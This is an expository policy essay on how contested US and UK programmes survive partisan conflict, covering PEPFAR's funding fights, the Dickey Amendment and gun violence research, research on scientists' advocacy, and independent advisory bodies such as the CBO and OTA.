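PEPFAR's opponents were mainly responsible for linking it to abortion, although the wording of the programme's strategy and its partners' statements about *Roe* contributed. In other cases, advocates often link their own cause to a separate dispute. Meisburger blamed Biden, accusing him of poisoning bipartisan support. The opponents' tactic worked partly because a lapse in the programme's authorisation would do so little immediate harm that neither party had to give way.

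Endorsements did not break the deadlock. Bush publicly asked Congress to renew the programme, but Chris Smith, the New Jersey Republican who had sponsored the 2018 renewal, led the push for new conditions in the House, and Congress missed the deadline. Some anti-abortion advocates had proposed a one-year renewal, which would postpone the argument until after the 2024 election. Congress passed a one-year renewal without the new conditions in March 2024. That renewal expired on 25 March 2025, and Congress did not replace it.

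The lapse ended eight requirements, including one that set aside at least 10% of direct HIV aid for orphans and vulnerable children. By then Donald Trump had restored the Mexico City policy. The anti-abortion groups got from the president what they could not get into law, although the next Democratic president can reverse it.

### The freeze and the $400 million

Trump's pause on foreign aid did far more damage than the lapse. On 24 January 2025 the State Department halted nearly all aid programmes. A waiver later let some HIV treatment resume, but clinics had closed, and the administration then ended 71% of HIV awards, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2026). Congress had not voted on the pause or the terminations, so PEPFAR's supporters there had no chance to vote against them.

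In June 2025, the White House asked Congress to cancel about $9.4 billion that it had already approved for foreign aid and public broadcasting, including $400 million for PEPFAR. Such a cancellation, known as a rescission, needs only a simple majority in the Senate. No Democrat supported the package, and the Republicans had 53 seats, so four Republican defections could defeat it.

Susan Collins of Maine, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, publicly opposed the PEPFAR cut, and several colleagues were uneasy about it. On 15 July Republican leaders and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, agreed to drop it. Michigan Public's *PEPFAR escaped the rescission ax. But where does it stand?* (2025) reports that the leaders wanted to avoid a revolt over PEPFAR. The Senate then passed the remaining cuts by 51 votes to 48, with Collins still opposed, and the House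 also passed them.

Dropping the cut reduced the leaders' planned savings by about 4% and helped them secure the other $9 billion. Public broadcasting also had Republican defenders, but it lost all its federal funding for the next two years. The package still took $500 million from other global health programmes.

The Save PEPFAR Coalition's *Stopping PEPFAR's Deadly Funding Slowdown* (2026) credits activists with the victory. The Heritage Foundation agreed that conservatives "were defeated" and blamed a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign by the Gates Foundation and other wealthy supporters. Both sides have reasons to exaggerate the campaign's power. Leaders needed to worry about only a few Republican votes. Those were probably easier to find for PEPFAR than for anything else on the list, because a Republican president had founded it and senators had seen its results. The restored Mexico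 City policy probably also helped by letting Republicans defend the money without appearing to weaken the rules on abortion.

House support was also stronger than the rescission request implied. That month the Republican-led Appropriations Committee proposed $9.5 billion for global health in 2026, most of it for PEPFAR. The Heritage Foundation calculated that this was 5% less than the year before and about two and a half times what Trump had requested.

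### Money that Congress approved and officials did not spend

After Congress approves money, the White House budget office has to release it to the State Department (apportionment). The State Department then has to commit it to particular organisations (obligation) before clinics can be paid. An administration can slow either step without asking Congress.

The Save PEPFAR Coalition reports that Vought withheld billions of dollars for months after the July vote and released them under pressure. By March 2026 the State Department still had $977 million of the 2025 money uncommitted, roughly triple the amount at the same point a year earlier and more than twice the cut that senators had blocked. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which carries out much of PEPFAR's work, had received $637 million of its usual $1.4 billion, enough to last until 1 April. The coalition is a campaign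 group, but its figures come from government spending data.

According to *Congress Funded Global Health*, by two experts at the health charity Partners In Health, the budget office set aside $2 billion of global health money in April 2026 for the cost of closing USAID, the aid agency that the administration had dismantled the year before. The office redirected about $650 million of this after Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which left $1.35 billion set aside for closing costs six weeks before the money was due to expire.

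### The America First strategy

In September 2025 the State Department published its America First Global Health Strategy. The department planned to replace grants to large international charities with agreements between governments, under which each country would gradually take over its own programme and pay more of the cost. The administration thus gave PEPFAR's critics, who had lost in Congress, much of what they wanted. Meisburger had asked for something similar in 2023, and the Heritage Foundation's *Heritage Expert* welcomed the strategy.

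The idea of a handover was not partisan in itself. In 2007 the Institute of Medicine had recommended moving from emergency relief to building local capacity, and many of PEPFAR's supporters agreed. The dispute was about how fast the handover should happen and which countries were ready. PEPFAR's reputation also seems to have influenced the strategy, which Think Global Health's *The New America First Global Health Strategy* reads as an attempt to win back Trump allies who had long supported global health.

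*Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that 35 countries had signed agreements by September 2026. Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia had refused, mainly because the United States demanded sensitive health data. The administration also denied further aid to South Africa, which has more people with HIV than any other country, largely over its laws on racial injustice and its case against Israel at the International Court of Justice. Supporters in Washington had no way to stop a president from tying AIDS treatment to foreign policy, even if they kept abortion out of their own request.

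### What happened to patients

Treatment held up better than the rest of the programme. KFF's review found that the number of people on HIV drugs was stable in the last quarter of the 2025 budget year, but fewer people were starting treatment, and prevention had shrunk sharply. Soon after taking office, the administration had limited PEPFAR's supply of preventive HIV medicine to pregnant and breastfeeding women.

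The size of the decline is uncertain. *PEPFAR Program Status*, by the AIDS research foundation amfAR, notes that some apparent falls come from clinics that stopped reporting when their grants ended. The government has also released little data. In December 2026, Think Global Health's *World AIDS Day* reported that the government had again failed to publish the HIV figures needed to judge results.

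These losses match the limits of the request. Evangelicals, activists and Republican senators had always shared the aim of keeping people with HIV alive, and the administration was most willing to continue that work. Prevention had been in dispute since 2003. The request left out other diseases altogether, including tuberculosis, the leading cause of death among people with HIV, and the administration cut the tuberculosis programme drastically too.

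The narrow request therefore protected PEPFAR's budget line and its reputation, which made it risky for Republican leaders to attack the programme directly. Neither was enough to keep clinics open, because although Congress can refuse to cut a budget, the administration employs the officials who sign the grants. PEPFAR's supporters had far less influence over those officials than over Congress.

### The next budget and the new Congress

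Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 State Department spending bill passed by House* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the House passed its 2027 State Department spending bill and merged it with legislation on voter identification. This tied foreign aid to another, unrelated dispute. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version in November, which Collins said would provide $4.6 billion more for global health than Trump had requested. PEPFAR had also lost an important Republican ally that year when Lindsey Graham, who had long chaired the Senate subcommittee on foreign aid, died.

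In *If the New Congress Restores US Aid Levels, It Must Support Women*, Kandpal expects the Democratic majorities taking over in January to have more room to raise aid budgets and to oversee how officials spend them. Oversight is probably more urgent, because even Republican majorities kept approving most of PEPFAR's funding.

Kandpal also wants Congress to repair the damage that the administration's policies have done to women and girls. The health case is strong, since young women in southern and eastern Africa face a high risk of HIV. But new language on reproductive health in a PEPFAR renewal would let anti-abortion groups oppose it on the same grounds as in 2023. A bill that only required officials to spend approved money on time and publish the results would be easier for Republicans to support, though Trump could still veto it.

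## Giving up advocacy to keep the research: gun violence and scientific neutrality

PEPFAR's supporters tried to keep abortion out of a programme about AIDS. Gun violence researchers had a harder task, because the most obvious use for their findings was in the dispute they had to avoid. Since 1996 Congress has forbidden the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to spend money promoting gun control, and for more than two decades the agency did very little gun research. The researchers eventually regained federal funding by accepting the ban. They practised technical neutrality, which means supplying evidence without advocating for a policy or a candidate.

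### The amendment of 1996

In 1993 the New England Journal of Medicine published a CDC-funded study that found that keeping a gun at home was strongly associated with a higher risk of homicide there. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main lobby for gun owners, then campaigned against the part of the agency that had funded the study, according to Good Morning America. It accused the researchers of bias. Mark Rosenberg, who ran the CDC's injury centre, made the charge easier to believe when he told the Washington Post in 1994 that Americans should learn to see guns as they had come to see cigarettes, as dirty, deadly and banned. Gun owners who read that had reason to doubt that his centre would ever publish a finding favourable to guns.

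In 1996 a House committee proposed cutting $2.6 million from the CDC's budget, the amount the agency had reportedly spent on gun research the year before. Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, added a sentence to the spending bill barring the agency from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". He complained of "federally funded political advocacy". The Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (2019) explains that Congress left the $2.6 million in the budget but told the agency to spend the same amount on traumatic brain injuries.

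Dickey's sentence did not mention research. CDC officials later told government auditors that they had read it as a ban on advocacy, but cut back on research because they had lost the money once and learned they could lose more. The wording also made caution safer, because nobody had defined "promote" and an official who knowingly spends federal money in a way Congress has not authorised can face a fine of up to $5,000 and two years in prison. Rosenberg, who lost his job in 1999, said in WABE's *After Two Decades, Congress To Resume Gun Violence Research Funding* that he took the amendment as a warning that Congress could "make your lives miserable".

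The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, offers a partial comparison. Congress extended the restriction to every agency in the health department in 2011, but NIH told the same auditors that it did not find the wording so limiting, and it kept funding some work on firearm safety. Unlike the CDC, NIH had not lost its gun research money, which suggests that the threat to the CDC's budget did more damage than the text of the amendment.

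By 2013 the campaign group Mayors Against Illegal Guns had calculated that the CDC's spending on preventing firearm injuries had fallen by 96%. Publications on gun violence fell by 64% between 1998 and 2012, according to a JAMA Internal Medicine study cited in Congressional Digest's *Pros & Cons of Gun Violence Research* (2020), and the number of researchers also fell. A 2017 analysis reported by WABE found that gun violence received 1.6% of the research money its death toll would predict, based on a comparison with other causes of death. One researcher quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health had gone 25 years without advising a doctoral student to specialise in guns. Restoring the money later could not quickly make up for the shortage of trained researchers.

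The gun industry's trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, disputes this history. In a 2018 post quoted by TheBlaze, it argued that the CDC "was never barred from any such research" and pointed to studies of suicide, lead exposure at shooting ranges and gun violence in Wilmington, Delaware. The association is right about the law, and the CDC did publish some work, but a handful of studies in two decades is very little for a cause of nearly 40,000 American deaths a year.

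### Why Democrats stopped trying to repeal it

Dickey later changed his mind. He and Rosenberg, once opponents, became close friends, and in 2012 they wrote in the Washington Post that research could reduce gun deaths as it had reduced deaths from car crashes and smoking. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bipartisan spending deal could end gun research stalemate* describes the friendship. Dickey's support carried unusual weight because it was hard to accuse the amendment's author of wanting to ban guns.

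But the money did not return until seven years after the endorsement. Barack Obama ordered the CDC to study gun violence in January 2013, a month after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, but Congress gave the agency no money for it. Dickey died in 2017. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, and students led protests across the country. The next month, the negotiators of a large spending law included a statement that the amendment did not stop the CDC from studying the causes of gun violence. They still provided no money, and the agency's leaders said they needed funds set aside for the subject.

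Democrats, who had spent years trying to repeal the amendment, then won the House in November 2018. In 2019 they left it in place and asked for $50 million for research instead, as The Hill's *Congress reaches deal to fund gun violence research* describes. Republicans controlled the Senate, and a senator who voted for repeal would have had to explain to gun owners why federal scientists should be free to campaign against them. With the amendment attached, a senator could vote for the money and point out that it couldn't be used for advocacy. Rosenberg had come to support the amendment for this reason, telling WABE that "it gives them cover."

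Several people involved described the bargain in similar terms. At the first House hearing on the subject in more than twenty years, Andrew Morral of RAND, a research organisation, passed on a suggestion that Congress keep the amendment as a "guard rail" and fund research alongside it. Andy Harris, a conservative Republican from Maryland, agreed that it was "a guard rail, that's all", according to the AAMC, which represents American medical schools. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat and a leading advocate of gun control, said the amendment's presence "might make people more comfortable". He also pointed out that a dedicated fund would make clear what the agency could do, with no need for repeal. The fund thus dealt with scientists' fear of breaking a vague rule, and the amendment stayed in place to reassure senators who feared gun owners.

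In December 2019 Congress approved $25 million for gun violence research, half for the CDC and half for NIH, and Donald Trump signed it into law. The NRA had always said that it opposed only biased research and advocacy, so the terms of the funding met its stated objection.

How much the amendment contributed is uncertain, because Congress never voted on the research money separately. The shootings and the new House majority probably explain why a deal happened in 2019 and not in 2012, when Dickey's endorsement was already available. The same House passed two bills to strengthen background checks on gun buyers, but the Senate did not vote on either. Republican senators were apparently willing to fund gun violence research that year but not to consider regulating guns.

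Democrats gave up less than it may seem when they stopped seeking repeal of the Dickey Amendment, because it expires each year unless Congress renews it. But Congress has renewed it every year since 1996, including when Democrats controlled both chambers in 2009–2010 and 2021–2022, because most spending bills need Republican votes in the Senate.

### The money under a hostile administration

The deal produced a small, steady programme. The Trace (2025), a news site that covers gun violence, counted at least $137.1 million in federal money for 127 projects since 2020. Sonali Rajan of Columbia University, whose first paper on gun violence had no funding, told The Trace (2024) that the landscape had changed completely. But Congress never raised the $25 million. The Biden administration asked for another $22.5 million for the CDC in 2024 but did not get it. By 2025, inflation had cut the value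 of the original sum by about a fifth.

Trump's second administration proposed ending the CDC's work on firearm injuries, along with programmes on asthma, drowning and tobacco, according to a list of proposed cuts published by NACCHO, the association of local health departments. In March 2025 Congress funded the government with a stopgap law that gave officials more freedom to redirect money from its intended purposes. The CDC then laid off more than 2,400 people, and its violence prevention division lost about three-quarters of its staff, according to the University of Michigan.

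In July the White House budget office used a footnote in a spending memo to block money for dozens of health programmes. Connecticut Public (2025) reported that five were in the injury centre, including those on firearm injury, youth violence and adverse childhood experiences. The budget office released the money on 20 August, about six weeks before it would have expired. The Hill's *White House restores stalled CDC research funds* (2025) reported that staff scrambled to award at least $200 million across the blocked programmes. Axios' *CDC cuts put injury tracking and prevention in limbo* (2025) reported that mass dismissals in October removed much of the injury centre, though the administration later reversed more than half of that round's dismissals across the health agencies.

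Neutrality could not have prevented most of this. The administration froze gun research together with programmes on nutrition and school health, so it was probably not reacting to anything gun researchers had said. The negotiations in Congress are a better test of neutrality, because legislators singled out gun research. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* (2026) reports the votes on the 2026 budget.

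| Step in the 2026 budget | Date | Vote | Gun violence research |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's request | May 2025 | None | End the CDC's programme |
| Senate committee | 31 July 2025 | 26–3 | Keep the money |
| House committee | 9 September 2025 | 35–28 | End the money and prohibit much of the research |
| Final law | 3 February 2026 | Senate 71–29, House 217–214 | Keep the money and the Dickey language |

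The House committee's proposed ban went much further than Dickey had in 1996. It would have stopped three health agencies, including the CDC and NIH, from funding or carrying out certain research on preventing gunshot deaths and injuries, even if no one used the results to argue for gun control. The committee also wanted to end the system that collects detailed information on violent deaths, according to Giffords' *House Republicans defund critical gun violence prevention programs*. Giffords is a gun-control group founded by Gabrielle Giffords, a former congresswoman who was shot in 2011.

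Senate Republicans did not accept either proposal. Giffords' *Senate Appropriators protect critical funding for gun violence prevention research* (2025) credited support from both parties on the committee. The votes are weak evidence of senators' views on gun research, because it accounted for about one dollar in 9,000 of a $226 billion bill. The small amount probably protected the funding, since few voters would notice if a Republican senator left it alone.

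The final law also made the CDC's share legally binding by adopting the amounts for the agency's injury programmes by reference. In earlier years Congress had specified the amount only in a statement accompanying the law, which an agency can ignore at the risk of angering its funders. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* lists $12.5 million for firearm research, the same as in 2019. In 1996, the CDC had obeyed a non-binding instruction from Congress to spend its gun research money on brain injuries.

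House Republicans tried again a few months later, in June 2026, when the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a 2027 health bill that would end the funding. The two agencies would lose $25 million in total, according to Giffords' *House Republicans advance bill to defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2026). COSSA, which lobbies for the social sciences, noted that the committee refused Trump's request to cut the whole CDC by nearly half. The committee's Republicans were therefore willing to protect much of the agency from their own president, but they still gave gun research nothing. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own health bill on 16 November, and the two chambers still have to settle their differences. Democrats will control both from January, which makes another attempt to end the funding unlikely for at least two years.

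Researchers have felt less secure than the final law suggests. In January 2026 the state-funded New Jersey Gun Violence Research Center (2026) reported far more grant applications than usual, which its director said was mostly because new federal opportunities had disappeared. The center raised its awards from about $700,000 a year to $1.1 million. In July, CDC (2026) published a forecast of $13.5 million for 12 new projects to evaluate ways of preventing firearm violence, starting in September 2027. Granted's *Research Grants to Rigorously Evaluate Innovative and Promising Approaches* (2026) took this as a sign that federal research was expanding. But a forecast does not commit the agency to any spending, and the projects would need a budget that Congress had not yet passed.

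### Experiments on scientists who take sides

Gun researchers accepted neutrality as a condition of funding. Scientists in other fields can choose whether to advocate, and the usual argument for staying neutral is that the public stops trusting scientists who take sides. Several experiments have tested this, and the results vary with what the scientist supports.

In October 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment conducted the next summer with 4,260 Americans. Randomly chosen participants read about the endorsement, while the others read an unrelated announcement about the journal's design. Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement trusted Nature much less than those who had not. They were also more than a third less likely to request the journal's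 articles about Covid vaccines when offered them, and they trusted American scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly at most.

The endorsement did not noticeably change anyone's opinion of either candidate, so the journal lost readers on the other side without winning votes for its candidate. Zhang measured the effects immediately, on people most of whom would never have come across a Nature editorial on their own. Outside the experiment, Trump supporters would have heard about the endorsement mainly from critics, so the real effect could have been weaker or stronger.

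Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017) found much less harm from policy advocacy. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, they showed 1,235 Americans a biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts under his name. The posts ranged from a plain report of a finding to support for a particular policy. Participants found him about equally credible in five of the six versions, including one calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. None of the posts affected trust in climate scientists as a group.

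The nuclear result shows that the loss of credibility depends on which policy a scientist advocates, as well as on the act of advocating. People may already expect a climate scientist to want limits on emissions, so hearing him ask for them may tell them nothing new. The experiment also had only about 200 people for each post, too few to detect a small loss of credibility. And an average over all participants can hide a loss among one party's supporters if the other party's supporters respond well.

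Scientists seem to lose more credibility when they show political loyalty. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, examined the posts of 98,000 scientists on Twitter between 2016 and 2022 and found a good deal of political comment. They then asked 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists to rate invented academics whose posts leaned left, leaned right or stayed neutral. Respondents rated the neutral academics as the most credible. The more strongly an academic's posts leaned in either direction, the less people trusted the academic and the research, and the less they wanted to read it. These effects were largest among people on the other side.

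These results can be reconciled. Kotcher's scientist spoke about his own subject and never mentioned a party, whereas Nature endorsed a candidate and the academics in the 2024 experiment signalled which side they were on. Supporting a carbon limit tells the audience what a scientist thinks about carbon, but campaigning for a party gives them a reason to question everything else he publishes. Motta (2018) found something similar outside the laboratory in *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists*. After the 2017 march, which many people saw as a protest against Trump, liberals viewed scientists more warmly and conservatives more coldly, although opinions of scientific research hardly changed.

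*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of about 72,000 people by Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), found that roughly half wanted scientists more involved in making policy. Americans are evenly split overall, but Pew found in late 2024 that about two-thirds of Democrats wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates, while about two-thirds of Republicans wanted them to establish the facts and stay out. For an advocate who needs Republican votes, Republicans' reactions matter more than national averages, and the evidence on those reactions mostly favours restraint.

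### The honest broker

The best-known defence of restraint is *The Honest Broker* (2007) by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. Pielke compares advising on policy to helping a visitor find somewhere to eat. An "issue advocate" tries to persuade the visitor to go to one particular restaurant. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions, such as which restaurants are open, but offers no preference. An "honest broker" describes all the options so that the visitor can choose according to taste and budget. A "pure scientist" explains nutrition and takes no interest in where the visitor eats.

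Pielke objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which scientists claim to be reporting facts while steering the audience towards one policy, but not to open advocacy. As Heninger argued about climate policy, the stealth kind encourages the policy's opponents to attack the science as well. The argument fits the early 1990s quite well. The 1993 study was about risk, but the official in charge of the funding had said publicly what he hoped Americans would come to think of guns, and the NRA treated the research as part of a campaign.

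Critics reply that silence abandons the public, because researchers who list every option without comment can leave a layperson as confused as before, like a doctor who describes five treatments and refuses to recommend one. Nature's editors argued similarly in a 2023 editorial responding to Zhang's findings. They accepted that endorsements might not change votes but said that science had to speak out when a candidate threatened to disregard evidence, and the journal endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024. Their position is defensible as a matter of conscience, but all the evidence is against it as a strategy for influencing the other party's supporters.

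A second reply is that sceptics will not believe in a scientist's neutrality anyway. In *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens surveyed 7,800 Americans about 35 scientific occupations and found that conservatives trusted almost all of them less than liberals did. The gap was smaller for occupations useful to industry, but it existed even in fields where scientists seldom say anything political. The researchers also tested five ways of raising conservatives' trust, and none worked. Republican confidence in scientists had already fallen sharply after 2020, and one neutral researcher can do little to change what people think of the profession. Choosing what to study also involves a judgement, and gun owners can fairly complain that research on gun deaths often ignores crimes that an armed victim prevented.

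The gun case partly answers this reply. The House committee voted to end the research after the agencies had worked under the amendment for six years, so neutrality clearly did not persuade everyone. But it only had to satisfy a few Republican senators, who could point to a legal restriction instead of relying on a scientist's good intentions. The restriction bound the agency whatever its staff privately thought, and Congress could punish a breach. An individual's promise to stay neutral offers much less reassurance. Pielke reaches a similar view by a different argument, suggesting that honest brokering is usually easier for a committee of experts who disagree with one another than for a single scientist.

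### What neutrality cost

The first drawback was that Congress provided no dedicated money for more than two decades, and then only half of what the House had asked for. The fight over repealing the Dickey Amendment caused part of the delay. In 2012, when Dickey himself was calling for research, Democrats could in principle have proposed funding with the amendment attached, but Republicans controlled the House and there is no sign that they would have agreed.

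The researchers also gave up much of their say on remedies. At the 2019 hearing, Morral suggested funding research that stayed away from policy and advocacy. Studies of gun storage, suicide and domestic violence fit easily within that limit. A study concluding that a particular law saves lives is also legal, but the scientists who write it have to consider whether a hostile congressman will call it promotion of gun control. Private foundations and some states pay for research on gun laws without the federal restriction, so these laws are still studied, but with less money and fewer people.

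Accepting the Dickey Amendment also left other restrictions in place. Since 2003, the Tiahrt Amendments have largely kept the federal firearms bureau from disclosing its records of where guns used in crimes came from, except for purposes such as law enforcement and national security. Those records would help researchers understand how criminals get weapons.

If researchers stay neutral, someone else has to argue for the policies. In this field, gun-control groups such as Giffords and Brady do that, and they are also the most vocal defenders of the research funding. When the House committee voted to end it in 2026, Giffords accused Republicans of acting "at the direction of their gun industry CEO campaign donors". A Republican senator who wants to keep the research would probably prefer that it had other supporters. Doctors, medical schools and the American Public Health Association also support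 the funding, and they can ask for it without attacking the legislators whose votes it needs.

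## Institutions meant to outlast a change of government

The Dickey Amendment reassured some Republican senators because it bound the CDC no matter who ran it. A depersonalised institution applies the same idea to a whole organisation, basing its authority on rules, procedure and expertise rather than on named leaders or a party. In principle, it gives the same advice after an election as before. Similarly, two neighbours who disagree about a boundary can agree to accept a surveyor's measurement before either knows what it will be.

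Advocates hope that an expert body will answer technical questions in place of politicians. A new government that wants a different answer has to publicly change the law or the body's membership, which takes time and may embarrass it. The body also gives both parties a source they can cite. A Republican governor who would not quote an advocacy group could recommend a vaccine because the federal advisers did.

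People who design these institutions have mostly relied on four protections. Creating the body by statute means that only the legislature can abolish it. Appointment rules, such as fixed terms or seats divided between the parties, stop one politician from choosing all the members. Funding that does not depend on a yearly vote makes the body harder to defund. Users in both parties who rely on its work have a reason to defend it.

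Independent funding is rare, and none of the five bodies compared here had it. It also gives less protection than it seems to. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, draws its budget from the Federal Reserve so that Congress cannot withhold it. But in 2025 Trump's acting director told the staff to stop work, and Congress nearly halved the amount the bureau could draw.

### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

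Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961 so that somebody in government would argue for arms control when diplomats and generals had other priorities. Its director could go directly to the president. A witness told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in 2008 that the agency's successes had depended on this independence. One of those successes was the 1993 extension of the pause in American nuclear tests, which for a long time no other part of the government had supported.

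But the president chose the agency's director and could dismiss him at any time, as Reagan did in 1983. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* found that the agency was in decline well before it was abolished. Other departments had acquired their own arms control experts, and under Reagan and George H. W. Bush the most influential advisers on the subject worked at the State Department.

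Jesse Helms, who became chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1995, regarded the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency as a leftover from the Cold War, according to ADST's *ACDA USIA Merger into State* (2016). He and the State Department both wanted the department to absorb the agency, although Vice President Al Gore had rejected an earlier merger plan, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*.

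In April 1997 President Clinton needed Senator Helms to let the Senate vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty banning those weapons. Clinton announced that he would close the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and the Senate approved the treaty within days, by 74 votes to 26. The Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam* describes the closure as part of what Clinton conceded to win approval. According to the association's *Not with a bang but a whimper*, both of his secretaries of state had wanted to merge the agency into the State Department, which made it easy for him to give up. A 1998 law abolished the agency (Counsel Stack, *22 U.S.C. § 6511*).

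John Holum, the last director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, suggested on its final day that its merger into the State Department might be a result of its success, because arms control had become more central to foreign policy (USIS Washington File's *Holum on State, ACDA Integration, March 31* (1999)). He later changed his mind. After Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons in 2013, he asked in the Arms Control Association's *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* why the United States was degrading its ability to negotiate and enforce such agreements.

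Closing the agency probably did not cause the Senate to reject the test-ban treaty six months later. Even before it closed, the agency could not persuade Helms to release the treaty from his committee. Like the Senate's Observer Group, it was useful to politicians who already wanted arms control.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment had much stronger protection against one-party control. Congress set it up in 1972 to study the effects of new technology. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. The board appointed a director for up to six years, and its chair alternated between the two chambers. The office set out options without recommending any. It produced about 750 reports and papers in just over two decades.

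Some Republicans thought the Office of Technology Assessment was biased. In 1984 it published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter, later Obama's defence secretary, doubted that Reagan's planned missile shield would work. The Heritage Foundation accused the office's staff of trying to discredit the plan, though it also praised the office's quality controls. Three outside reviewers had supported the paper, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate in 1988 that the office had lost any claim to be objective.

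The rules for requesting a study also limited the office's support. Only committee chairs, the board or the director could start one. Democrats controlled the House and chaired every House committee throughout the office's working life, so a Republican representative could ask for a study only through a Democratic chair or the board. Most studies took 18 months to two years, often longer than Congress spent on the legislation they were meant to inform.

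Republicans won the House in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and Congress's own budget was an obvious place to start. In March 1995 the office had 190 employees and a budget of about $22 million, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* describes the closure as a political gesture to show that Republicans were serious about cutting waste. Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the bill, said the office did a good job but duplicated other agencies' work.

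The balanced board did win the office some Republican defenders. Amo Houghton proposed moving most of its staff and money to the Congressional Research Service, and the conservative Henry Hyde spoke in favour. The House agreed to a transfer, but a Senate committee objected that it would harm the research service, and the final law closed the office instead. In 2019 the office's admirers argued that the board had created support in both parties that "nearly saved it" (Rep. Casten's office, 2019).

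Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office still exists on paper. It has no money, and nobody has appointed its board since 1995. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final budget left the money out. That same year the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, opened a science and technology unit with 49 staff and plans for 140. Congress thus recovered much of the office's function after 24 years by giving it to an agency that both parties already used.

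Gun research funding survived partly because $25 million was too little for voters to notice. Republicans eliminated the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, although it cost about the same, because they wanted voters to notice the cut.

### Why the Congressional Budget Office survived

The Republicans who closed one small congressional agency in 1995 relied on another, the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation. They were pressing Clinton to balance the budget and insisted that he use the office's figures. The law that ended the first government shutdown that November explicitly required their use.

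Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974. Its formal protections are no stronger than the Office of Technology Assessment's were, and it depends on a yearly budget. The Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore appoint its director for a four-year term, and either chamber can remove the director by a simple vote. A party that controls both chambers can therefore choose any director it wants.

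Directors of the Congressional Budget Office have published figures that hurt the party that chose them. In 1994 Robert Reischauer, whom Democratic leaders had picked, reported that Clinton's health care plan would increase the deficit in its early years, although the White House had promised savings. In 2017 Keith Hall, whom Republican leaders had picked, estimated that the House Republicans' replacement for the Affordable Care Act would leave 23 million more people without insurance. Some Republicans then tried to abolish the office's budget analysis division, but the House rejected the proposal 309 to 116, with most Republicans voting against it.

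Both parties keep the Congressional Budget Office because they need it constantly. It estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and the rules for passing budget bills with a simple majority rely on such estimates. The majority needs to know what a bill would cost before bargaining over it. The minority wants a credible estimate to use against the majority, and most members expect to be in the minority eventually. The office also recommends no policies, so legislators who dislike an estimate need not fear that it serves someone else's goal.

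Legislators can still get around the Congressional Budget Office's estimates. In 2025 the office estimated that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate Republicans measured the bill against a baseline that assumed the 2017 tax cuts would continue, which removed most of that cost from their official total. They also attacked the office, but they did not replace it.

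### Britain's Climate Change Committee

Britain tried to make its climate policy outlast changes of government. The Climate Change Act of 2008 set a target for cutting emissions by 2050 and created the Climate Change Committee, a group of independent experts, to advise on how to reach it. The House of Commons passed it by 463 votes to 3. A Labour government introduced the bill, but David Cameron, then leader of the opposition Conservatives, had campaigned for one.

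The Act limits total emissions over five-year periods. Parliament sets these limits, called carbon budgets, about 12 years ahead. The committee recommends a level, and ministers who choose a different one have to publish their reasons. Each year the committee reports on progress, and the government has to reply. The courts can enforce these duties. In 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that Conservative ministers' plans for meeting the budgets broke the law.

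This system lasted through 14 years of Conservative-led government. In 2019, Theresa May's government adopted the committee's advice to aim for net zero emissions by 2050, and Boris Johnson's later adopted the committee's proposed budget for the mid-2030s. A former Conservative minister, John Gummer, chaired the committee for more than a decade and often criticised his own party. Emissions are now about half their 1990 level, though part of that fall came from the switch from coal to gas in the 1990s, before the Act.

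In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act, which would also end the committee's role. She argued that it raised energy bills and let targets override ministers' judgement. May called this a catastrophic mistake. Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives that had overtaken them in the polls, already opposed net zero. The near-unanimous vote of 2008 did not protect the Act from repeal, because a British government with a majority in the Commons can repeal almost any law.

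Conservatives who want repeal also have a reasonable complaint about neutrality. The committee is impartial about how to reach the target, but the law requires it to take the target itself as given. Its advice looked technical while both parties accepted the goal, but a politician who rejects the goal can describe the same advice as campaigning. The Congressional Budget Office avoids this problem because it can estimate the cost of a carbon tax and of repealing one without favoring either.

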